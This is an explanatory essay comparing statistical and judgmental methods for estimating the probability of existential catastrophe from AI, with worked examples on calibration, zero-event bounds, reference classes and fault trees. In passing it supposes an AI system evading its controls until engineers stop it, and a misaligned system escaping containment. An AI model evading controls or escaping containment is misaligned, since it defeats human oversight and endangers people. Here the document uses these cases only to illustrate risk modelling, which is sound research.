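# Quantifying existential risk from AI: statistical and judgmental methods compared

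## What the probability means and how a method can be judged

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or do comparably large and permanent damage to humanity's future. Researchers have tried to estimate its probability since at least 2008, when the organisers of a conference on global risks in Oxford polled their participants. Estimates in a database compiled by Aird (2020) differ by a factor of a thousand, from 0.05%, by James Fodor in a critical review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to 50%, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The spread comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from people estimating different things. A reader has to account for those differences in what was estimated before asking whose method was better.

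### Which event, by when, and given what

Human extinction is the narrowest of the events called "AI existential risk". Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any outcome in which people survive but humanity permanently and drastically loses its prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Forecasting studies commonly define global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, from which humanity might recover completely. For a fixed horizon, the probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of existential catastrophe. The probability of global catastrophe could be higher or lower than that of existential catastrophe, since AI systems could in principle take permanent control of the world without killing a tenth of its people.

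Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation shows how much a probability depends on the threshold chosen. For most of its hazards, it gives one figure for an impact large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in collapse, and another for civilisation collapsing without recovery or all human life ending. Rowe and Beard (2018) list both figures in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. For a global pandemic in the next 100 years, the first is 5% and the second 0.0001%, which is 50,000 times smaller. For nuclear war the figures are 5% and 0.005%, and for AI both are 0–10%. Perhaps the report's contributors believed that a serious AI disaster would probably be a total one, but a range that starts at zero seems more likely to reflect a lack of grounds for distinguishing the two outcomes.

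Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out the structure behind such gaps in a 2020 paper. In his summary for the institute, GCRI, he treats the probability of existential catastrophe as the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity, wherever one sets that minimum. It is therefore a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(severity above the threshold, given the event)

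In the pandemic figures above, the second factor is 1 in 50,000. The two factors need different kinds of study. For AI, the first might concern how often developers lose control of a capable system, while the second concerns whether people could contain the damage and rebuild. If an estimate gives only the product, readers can't tell how much each factor contributes to it.

The meaning of an estimate depends on the period it covers as well as the severity of the outcome. If a risk is constant at *p* per year, the probability that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so 0.2% a year comes to about 18% over a century. Aird uses this kind of conversion to put estimates of total existential risk on a common scale. For example, the philosopher John Leslie's 30% for extinction within five centuries becomes about 7% per century. The conversion is unreliable for AI because the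 danger depends on when somebody builds sufficiently advanced systems, so the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over the years. Nobody can therefore calculate a figure for 2050 from a figure for 2100 by arithmetic alone.

An estimate also depends on whether it assumes that advanced AI will arrive. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does, can report either 10%, which assumes arrival, or 5%, which does not. Published figures include both kinds. Participants in the 2008 Oxford poll gave a median of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100, with no condition attached. In a later survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and asked about its long-run effect. The mean probability given for "extremely bad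 (existential catastrophe)" was 18%. The two results differ in condition, outcome, time horizon and type of average. A mean can be far above a median when a few respondents give very high answers. Aird records, for example, that in July 2019 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8%. Rowe and Beard mistakenly list the 18% as a probability of extinction, although the survey option was existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

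Some entries in Aird's database measure other things. Fodor's 0.05% covers a single pathway to catastrophe and leaves out misuse of AI. Paul Christiano's 2019 figure of roughly 10% is how much failure to align AI systems with human intentions lowers the expected value of the future, not the probability of an event.

Estimates usually also depend on an unstated assumption about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review that first appeared in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep mitigating a risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this overstates future risk in most cases because it ignores new technical and political remedies, though economic development can also make global systems more fragile.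 A high estimate may itself lead people to do more to prevent the disaster, which would make the estimate wrong.

### Frequency and credence

On the frequentist view, a probability describes how often something happens in repeated observations. Historians of medicine count about ten influenza pandemics in the past 250 years, which gives a rate of about 4% a year, and anyone who doubts the figure can recount the pandemics. Neither human extinction nor the arrival of AI systems that outmatch humanity has ever happened, so the method has no cases to count.

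Nearly all the numbers on AI are therefore credences, that is, degrees of belief. The person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in by Bayes' theorem, which in its most convenient form reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When evidence is plentiful, people who start with very different odds end up with similar ones, because the ratios multiply and outweigh the starting odds. Beard and colleagues point out that this does not happen with existential risk, because evidence is sparse and the prior keeps most of its influence on the answer. They add that a credence can still be criticized, since its holder has to give reasons that others can dispute or update.

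A credence alone also doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. Two people may both say 5%, one after years of study and the other as a casual guess. Rowe and Beard would like risk assessors to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives a finding both a probability term, such as "likely" (66–100%), and a separate confidence grade based on the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. They suggest that an assessor might be far more confident in a probability for asteroid impacts than in one for "deadly AI". Few published AI figures come with such a grade.

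A probability can also mislead if it was chosen for a purpose other than estimating risk. The *Stern Review* of the economics of climate change (2006) contains a 10% probability of human extinction by the end of the century, and writers on existential risk have since repeated it. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern chose the figure to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, and wanted a value that his audience would not think too low. Aird left it out of his database for that reason.

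### Calibration, the Brier score and why waiting does not help

We can check ordinary forecasters against what later happens. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so we learn very little about it from the outcome of a single forecast.

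Calibration alone is also too easy. Suppose it rains on 30 days in every 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 25 of the days and 10% on the other 75, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. She is equally well calibrated, but she has told her listeners something. The Brier score separates the two. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all questions:

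Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first forecaster above scores 0.21 and the second 0.09. Lower is better, which needs saying because Beard and colleagues, in describing how one forecasting project weighted its participants, refer to the best of them as having the "highest Brier scores".

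Now apply this to AI. One group says that the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 3%, and another says 0.38%, figures that come from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The groups differ by a factor of almost eight, and a government that took the first seriously might well act differently from one that took the second. Suppose that everyone waits until 2100 and humanity is still there. The first group gave survival a probability of 0.97 and the second gave it 0.9962, so the likelihood ratio is

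0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03

in favour of the second group. An observer who began by thinking the two equally credible would end, after three quarters of a century, at about 50.7% to 49.3%. The Brier scores are hardly more helpful. The first group would score 0.0009 and the second about 0.00001, a difference that one moderately bad forecast on an everyday question would wipe out.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the groups this way would take about 112 independent worlds, all of which survived. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first group by nearly eight to one, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. The outcome therefore cannot settle which group or which method was right. We can judge a method only by how it turns evidence into a number and how it has performed on questions that do resolve.

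### Statistical, judgmental and hybrid methods

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into two main classes. Statistical techniques project measured quantities forward, most commonly by extrapolating a trend. The paper's best example is a chart from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Judgmental techniques draw on people's opinions. They include interviews, surveys, Delphi panels (experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between), prediction markets (traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens) and forecasting tournaments. A third heading in the paper's research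 agenda includes hybrid methods.

The paper is about the pace of AI progress and does not estimate the risk of catastrophe. It used its own Delphi panel to decide which questions and methods deserved priority. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 finished the second round. The panel thought statistical methods were more promising and judgment was a useful supplement.

That preference does not carry over easily to existential risk. Chess ratings formed a long series in a single unit, with a clear endpoint, and nobody has a comparable series for the approach of an AI catastrophe. Many attempts at the problem are hybrids. Fault trees (which trace a failure back to its possible causes), chains of premises, and Bayesian networks (which map how each variable depends on others) all have exact rules for combining probabilities, but for AI the probabilities themselves are mostly somebody's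 opinion.

### The review by Beard, Rowe and Fox

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, made the first systematic comparison of methods for this kind of risk. They complained that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of human extinction high without using any rigorous method, and they evaluated seven methods. The simplest was to ask a person for a considered overall judgment. A more demanding method, evidential reasoning, asks the assessor to state how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two need not add up to 100%. For example, a fact about human adaptability might give 30% support to survival over the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, leaving 60% uncommitted. A formula then combines the pieces of evidence. Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on criteria that included the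 effort they take, the transparency of their inputs, their credibility with academics and policymakers, and their accuracy in other contexts. They recommended using the methods in combination.

Beard, Rowe and Fox took the question up with a broader survey of practice. Their review, which grew out of Rowe and Beard's working paper of 2018, draws on 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, covering 13 kinds of hazard. It interprets "existential" loosely, to include the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes associated with it. The authors sort the work into ten methods and rate each on four criteria:

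- Rigour: whether the method makes good use of the limited evidence, draws on a wide range of expertise and can absorb new information.
- Uncertainty: whether it lets people state how unsure they are, avoids hiding or compounding sources of doubt, and helps to correct bias.
- Accessibility: whether a small research group has the time and skill to apply it.
- Utility: whether the results are credible, informative and useful to people choosing policies.

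The scale runs from Very Low to High. Beard and colleagues call the assessment informal and do not claim that the four criteria matter equally. These are their full ratings. An asterisk appears to mark a rating they are less confident in.

| Method | Used for (as of the review) | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Existential risk in general | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | High |
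| Extrapolation and toy modelling | Asteroids, volcanoes, space, particle physics, pandemics, nuclear war | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | AI, nuclear war | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | No existential hazard yet | High / Medium | High | Medium* | Low |
| Adapting large-scale models | Climate, asteroids, pandemics | High | High | High | Very Low |
| Individual subjective opinion | Climate, asteroids, nuclear war, existential risk in general | Low / Medium | Very Low | Low | High |
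| Aggregated opinion surveys | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general | Medium | Low | Low | Medium* |
| Weighted aggregation | No existential hazard yet | Low / Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Nuclear war, pandemics, existential risk in general | High / Medium | Medium* | Medium* | Low |
| Prediction markets | Existential risk in general | Medium | Low | Low | Medium* |

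"Analytical approaches" means chiefly the doomsday argument, which starts from the premise that a randomly placed observer is unlikely to be very near the beginning of human history. Estimates from different versions range from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century, and none of them uses any information about AI. "Weighted aggregation" means giving more weight to the forecasts of people with better records. The review includes superforecasters here, people identified in forecasting tournaments as accurate on short-range questions. "Enhanced solicitation" means trying to improve the experts' judgment by training them, questioning them more carefully, or having them exchange reasons, as in a Delphi panel.

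The paper found no clear winner, since every method rates Low or worse on at least one criterion. Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and enhanced solicitation did best overall, but all three are hard to carry out. The paper advises choosing a method to suit the purpose and the resources available. It rejects Tonn and Stiefel's proposal to put the results of every method before a panel of experts for a final judgment, arguing that this would obscure useful differences between the methods and could introduce bias. Its one recommendation specific to AI is that more structured ways of combining expert opinion should replace the loose surveys that dominated the subject.

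That recommendation follows from the results of the literature search. By the authors' count, 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI, even the one behind the "AI" entry in the fault-tree row. The AI figures were also not independent of one another. Rowe and Beard's working paper lists four: the Oxford poll, the survey by Müller and Bostrom, a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the 0–10% of Pamlin and Armstrong. The last of these cites as sources the Oxford poll and a blog post that collected people's estimates, so treating the four as separate confirmations would count some of the same opinions twice.

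The table's grades are also expert judgment, since they are the considered opinion of three authors and the colleagues they consulted. The four criteria do not include accuracy. Tonn and Stiefel had asked how accurate a method had proved in other contexts, whereas in the later review a record of good forecasts can raise a grade only indirectly, through rigour or credibility. This puts superforecasting and prediction markets at a disadvantage, because the main reason to consider them is their record on questions that resolved. Their low grades may still be right, because a record on short-term questions may not extend to a question about 2100.

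Besides his point about severity, Baum notes in his reply that methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated badly on accessibility, so better methods take more effort. The extremes of the table fit this pattern. Adapted large-scale models rate High on everything except accessibility, where they rate Very Low, and the three methods with High accessibility rate no better than Low / Medium elsewhere. Weighted aggregation is an exception because it is both difficult and poorly rated. Baum also questions whether a decision always needs the number.

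In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but argue that researchers could easily improve on both sides of it. The original review gives good reason to agree. Writing out one's assumptions and saying how unsure one is take almost no effort, yet most of the studies it covers did neither properly. Beard, Rowe and Fox attribute this to concern for reputation, since an expert who admits doubt looks less credible and one who shows the reasoning gives others the chance to find mistakes. They are also concerned that the term "existential catastrophe" can be either descriptive or a value judgment. Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a surviving humanity has lost its prospects depends partly on what one thinks those prospects were worth, so two forecasters who agree on every future event could still give different probabilities of existential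 catastrophe.

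## Extrapolation from past data and large-scale models

The simplest statistical method is to count how often something has happened and assume that the rate will hold. Rowe and Beard cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo's example of Parkfield, California, where six earthquakes struck between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart. On that pattern, the next was due in 1988, but it came in 2004. Woo argues that each of the six could have happened in a different year. The even spacing was partly luck, and it made the forecast too confident.

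The method also assumes that conditions stay the same. A count of past laboratory accidents overstates the risk if laboratories have since become safer. David Manheim, cited by Beard and colleagues, argues that a count of past pandemics may understate the risk because people now travel more, live in denser cities and keep animals in factory farms. With AI, conditions change every time somebody builds a more capable system, and there are no past existential catastrophes to count.

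### Zero events in 300 releases

A count of zero still carries some information. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster. The probability that all of them end safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record, we solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is an upper 95% confidence limit. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug could still cause it in up to 1 patient in 1,000.

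Suppose developers have released 300 AI models and none has caused an existential catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk is then 3/300, or 1% per release, though the actual risk could be far lower or even zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate by adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary safe outcome to the record. The estimate is 1/302, or about 0.33%, and it is above zero only because of the imaginary disaster.

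A limit of 1% per release still allows a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 releases. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million safe releases.

Even the 1% limit holds only if the 300 releases are comparable with the next one. Many early models could not have caused a catastrophe, so their harmlessness is no evidence about a model that could. If only five of the 300 had the relevant abilities, *n* is 5 and the upper limit is 45%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is accurate only above about 30 trials, so this figure comes from the full equation.) If the next model will be the first with those abilities, *n* is zero and the record sets no limit. Many releases are also updates of the same model, so they are not independent and the effective number of trials is smaller than 300.

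*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question is not a problem for human extinction, which nobody would overlook. The second is a problem, because an AI model released last month might contribute to a disaster several years from now. Follow-up is therefore incomplete for recent releases, which are the most relevant ones.

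Past data are also subject to a selection effect, which writers on existential risk call the anthropic shadow. An event that would have killed everyone who might record it cannot appear in the record, however probable it was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for this when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates ignore it.

### Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class

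*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no suitable class of past events to count instead of AI releases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. Choosing a class always takes some judgment, which might change the answer by 20% for car accidents but matters much more for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, though he still thinks such classes are useful. The essay argues that a suitable class is much harder to find for extinction from AI than for Tetlock's examples. It rejects extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution,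 and accidents with mass deaths because they provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Species extinctions provide one source of base rates. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. Our own species has survived for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 0.1% per century. These figures are useful for asteroids and volcanoes, which were present throughout that time, but AI is new. Another approach is to count the species that came into contact with a far more capable one. That class would include the Neanderthals and many of the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived, and its extinction rate would be much higher. The estimate depends almost entirely on which class AI resembles, and we can't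 determine that from the fossil record.

When disasters are too rare to count, researchers can use near misses to estimate how often they happen. Beard and colleagues report Woo's example of an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth with a probability of 0.004 per year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no impact. But astronomers could also count the asteroids that passed close by. If we ignore gravity, about 100 asteroids come within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for each one that hits it, because the target area is 100 times as large. Forty such passes in a century would therefore imply a strike rate of about 0.004 per year, and a count of forty is large enough to be fairly reliable.

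For AI, as for most human affairs, analysts can't use geometry to infer the rate of catastrophes from the rate of near misses. Rowe and Beard point out that analysts who leave out near misses will underestimate the risk, while those who include them have to decide which ones count, and no objective distance defines when an aircraft has "nearly" hit a building. Martin Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war illustrates this difficulty. He multiplied the frequency of crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by the probabilities of the further steps to war, and he openly left out some evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". An AI system that evaded its controls until engineers stopped it might reasonably count as a near miss. But estimating the probability of catastrophe from such incidents would require knowing the fraction that engineers fail to stop and that then become catastrophic,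 and that fraction is the main thing in dispute.

A third approach extrapolates from small incidents to large ones. Researchers have done this for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, assuming that sizes follow a power law:

P(size greater than *x*) = (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*α*)

where *x*₀ is the smallest size in the data and *α* sets how quickly large events become rare. Suppose that the records start at incidents that kill 1,000 people, and the question is about one that would kill a billion. The second is a million times larger. If *α* is 1, one incident in a million will be that bad, and if *α* is 0.5, one in a thousand will. A modest error in the exponent, estimated from small incidents, thus becomes a huge error at the far end. Jeffrey Love, comparing two estimates for a repeat of the great solar storm of 1859, concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly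 unlikely and surprisingly likely".

The essay on reference classes accepts extrapolation for asteroid impacts because scientists have observed thousands of small ones, can relate an asteroid's energy to how often such impacts happen, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global disaster. AI incidents, by contrast, have no common unit of size, and it is not clear that a loss of control over a very capable system would be a larger version of today's failures, produced by the same process. Roman Yampolskiy has extrapolated from past AI failures, but Beard and colleagues note that he did not put a probability on future ones.

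The argument against reference classes seems right about the event as a whole but less convincing about its parts. GCRI's formula splits a catastrophe into an initial event and the chance that it becomes severe enough, and researchers could in principle count initial events such as containment failures. A dispute about laboratory viruses shows what can happen when researchers count one factor and have to assume the rest.

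### The gain-of-function estimates

Gain-of-function experiments, in the sense that matters here, make a virus more virulent or better at spreading between mammals. In 2014 the United States government paused new funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the danger with a two-step model:

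P(pandemic) = P(a laboratory worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide)

They estimated the first factor from American records, which showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They took the second factor, 5% to 60%, from simple models of epidemics. The product is between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year.

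Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam carried out some of these experiments, on how influenza spreads between ferrets. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied with the same model and records, but adjusted both factors for the precautions at his laboratory. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every adjustment.

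| Fouchier's adjustment | Effect on the probability | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none), per person with access | Below 1 in 70,000 per person-year | Zero cases do not justify so low a limit, and some people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
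| Vaccination of staff | Multiply by 0.35 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | The drugs may not work on an engineered strain |
| Infected staff shed less virus | Divide by 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | Somebody must first notice the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Divide by 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

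The factors in the first four rows lower the probability of infection to less than 1 in 10 million per person-year. Those in the last three lower the chance of onward spread from 5–60% to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Fouchier multiplied the two probabilities and allowed for the ten people with access to his laboratory. He concluded that an infection would occur and spread further far less often than once in 33 billion years. His figures per laboratory-year are 30 million to 40 million times lower than those of Lipsitch and Inglesby.

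The rule of three applies to the first row. Fouchier took zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to show a rate below 1 in 2,044. The upper 95% limit is actually 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% he was trying to replace. He then lowered the figure further by switching to person-years, since the records averaged about 34 people with access per laboratory and he had ten. The choice of unit can also raise the estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a second set of records with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker each year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would expect an infection about once every ten years, which is 50 times their other rate of 0.2%.

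Fouchier's multiplication also assumes that the precautions work in every case. Suppose the two factors of 100 and the factor of 2 are all correct, but 1% of infections go unnoticed or happen outside the laboratory, where none of these precautions applies. Those cases alone keep the average chance of spread at about 1% of its original value, so the total reduction is a factor of about 100 instead of 20,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that in three American incidents publicised at the time, staff had taken dangerous material out of containment believing it was safe.

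Lipsitch and Inglesby have the stronger argument on these points, though their figures are, as they say, only illustrative. Their infection rate comes from ordinary high-containment laboratories, some of which may be less careful than Fouchier's, and the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels. Both sides had also taken a position on whether the work should continue. In a later, much more detailed assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%.

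In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie extended that estimate to human extinction. They doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed, for the purposes of the model, that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The resulting risk is about 1.6 to 80 in 100 million per year. The earlier steps rest on a long and careful study, but the final factor of 10,000 is an assumption, and it affects the result more than any other step. Biosecurity also has recorded accidents, known pathogens and several past pandemics to draw on, none of which has a close equivalent in AI.

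### What a large-scale model adds

A large-scale model simulates the system that produces the danger, instead of estimating the risk with a single multiplication. An epidemic model, for example, divides a population into groups, specifies how often they meet and how infection passes between them, and computes the course of an outbreak day by day. Modellers can check it against past outbreaks. They can then run it thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities and count how many runs exceed a given number of deaths. The share of runs that do is the estimated probability of a catastrophe of that size, which still depends on the model's assumptions.

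Beard and colleagues, who rated this method highest for rigour, found that researchers had adapted such models to extreme risks in three ways. Some applied the model directly to the extreme case, as when epidemiologists simulated a modern version of the 1918 influenza. Others used the modellers' published uncertainty to estimate the probability of very bad outcomes, as Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman did for climate change. A third group decided that some part of the model was wrong and corrected the output. Beard and colleagues are wary of attempts to do the last two with little effort. Most of these models were not built for catastrophes, so the worst runs are outliers, and specialists disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as signs that the model has failed.

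None of the adapted models in the review dealt with AI. Researchers have since built detailed models of AI progress and its economic effects. Many are "compute-centric", projecting progress from trends in computing power and spending on it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that central estimates from compute-centric models and prediction markets for the arrival of artificial general intelligence now fall in the 2030s. They define artificial general intelligence as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also find that no independent researchers have properly tested the influential models. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, publish how much the results change when the inputs change, and compare predictions with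 events, as happens with climate models.

Better testing would improve the predicted dates, but it would improve estimates of existential risk only in models that include that risk.

### Models of AI progress

The best-known early example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her main input was the amount of computation that such training would need, which she inferred from biology. Her lowest anchor, about 10^24 operations, was the computation a human brain performs in the roughly one billion seconds it takes to reach adulthood, assuming about 10^15 operations per second. Her highest, around 10^41, was an estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems during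 evolution. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which combined the size of the brain with the amount of data that neural networks seemed to need.

She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would become cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. Comparing the falling requirement with the rising budget gave a probability for each year, with a median around 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median forward to about 2040. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but later models still compare the computation required with the computation available. The essay on reference classes criticises forecasts of this type because assumptions about the brain are much less certain than the physics of asteroids. It also objects that they do not address loss of control at all. That objection is more important here, because Cotra's calculation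 ends when somebody can afford to train the system.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a more elaborate model, GATE, in 2025. Epoch calls it an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that links a physical process to an economy. Users set, among other things, how much computation full automation would require, how quickly research improves chips and algorithms, and how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. In the model, investment buys more computation and better algorithms, which allow AI to take over a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for further investment. The model projects economic growth, wages, investment and the share of work that AI performs over time.

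Climate-economics models usually have a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into economic loss. Economists disagree about its shape, but they can at least test part of it against the effect of hot years on harvests. GATE has no corresponding function that converts more capable AI into a chance of disaster, so humanity survives in every run, whether the user makes growth faster or slower.

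The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on the stage at which AI begins to speed up AI research. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, starts from measurements of how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before AI systems fail at it too often. These measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The other main inputs are forecasts of computing power and research staff, and estimates of how much AI helps with coding and with choosing good experiments. In the model, as AI systems take over more of this work, algorithms improve faster, which produces better systems. The modellers run the simulation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges of values, to obtain a spread of dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding, and a spread for how quickly superintelligence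 would follow.

Those dates matter to the risk because a fast transition would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake. The simulation doesn't compute the chance that the resulting systems are misaligned or the chance that people fail to contain them, and one would need both to turn the dates into a probability of catastrophe.

### Growth against existential risk

Extinction does appear in a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version a society chooses the number of years *T* for which it will use advanced AI. During that time consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a probability *δ* that AI kills everyone. When the society stops, it keeps the consumption it has reached and faces no further risk. It chooses *T* to maximise

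e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first term is the probability of surviving *T* years, and the second is the wellbeing that people get from consumption, which starts at *c*₀. One more year of AI makes people richer but exposes them to the risk again. The two effects balance when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing while they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises and eventually reaches the limit.

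Jones initially sets *v* at 6, which roughly fits estimates of how Americans trade money against risks to their lives. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk (*δ*) of 1% a year, the society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years. People are then about 55 times richer, and the probability that AI has killed everyone by then is 33%. If the benefits of consumption level off faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If *δ* is 2%, the limit falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, so the society should never begin in either case.

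The 33% is the 1% annual risk of extinction that Jones assumed, accumulated over the 40 years that his model yields, though it could easily be mistaken for an estimate produced by the model. His assumption is reasonable for his purpose, which is to find out how much risk would be worth taking for a given amount of growth, but the annual figure has to come from outside the model. His is the only one of these four models that includes a probability of extinction.

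## Fault trees

A fault tree combines the probabilities of smaller events to estimate the probability of a larger one, such as the annual risk of extinction that Jones had to assume. The method suits machines like nuclear reactors, where disasters are too rare for their frequency to be measured but pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the method's first large-scale use.

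### Building and calculating a tree

The analyst starts by naming the outcome to be explained, called the top event. The analyst then asks what could directly cause it, what could cause each of those causes, and so on down to basic events whose probabilities somebody can measure or at least estimate. Logic gates connect each event to the causes below it. An AND gate means all of the causes must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

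The analyst then gives each basic event a probability and calculates upward. If the causes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formulas are

AND: P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that none of the causes occurs. Adding the probabilities would double-count cases where two causes occur together.

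Suppose the top event is a catastrophe caused by a particular AI system, and two routes lead to it. In the first, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend (probability 0.3), AND containment fails (0.2). This route has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. In the second, thieves steal a copy of the system (0.1) AND use it to cause a catastrophe (0.2), which gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An OR gate joins the two routes, so the top event has a probability of 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.0788, or about 8%. All four inputs are invented for the example.

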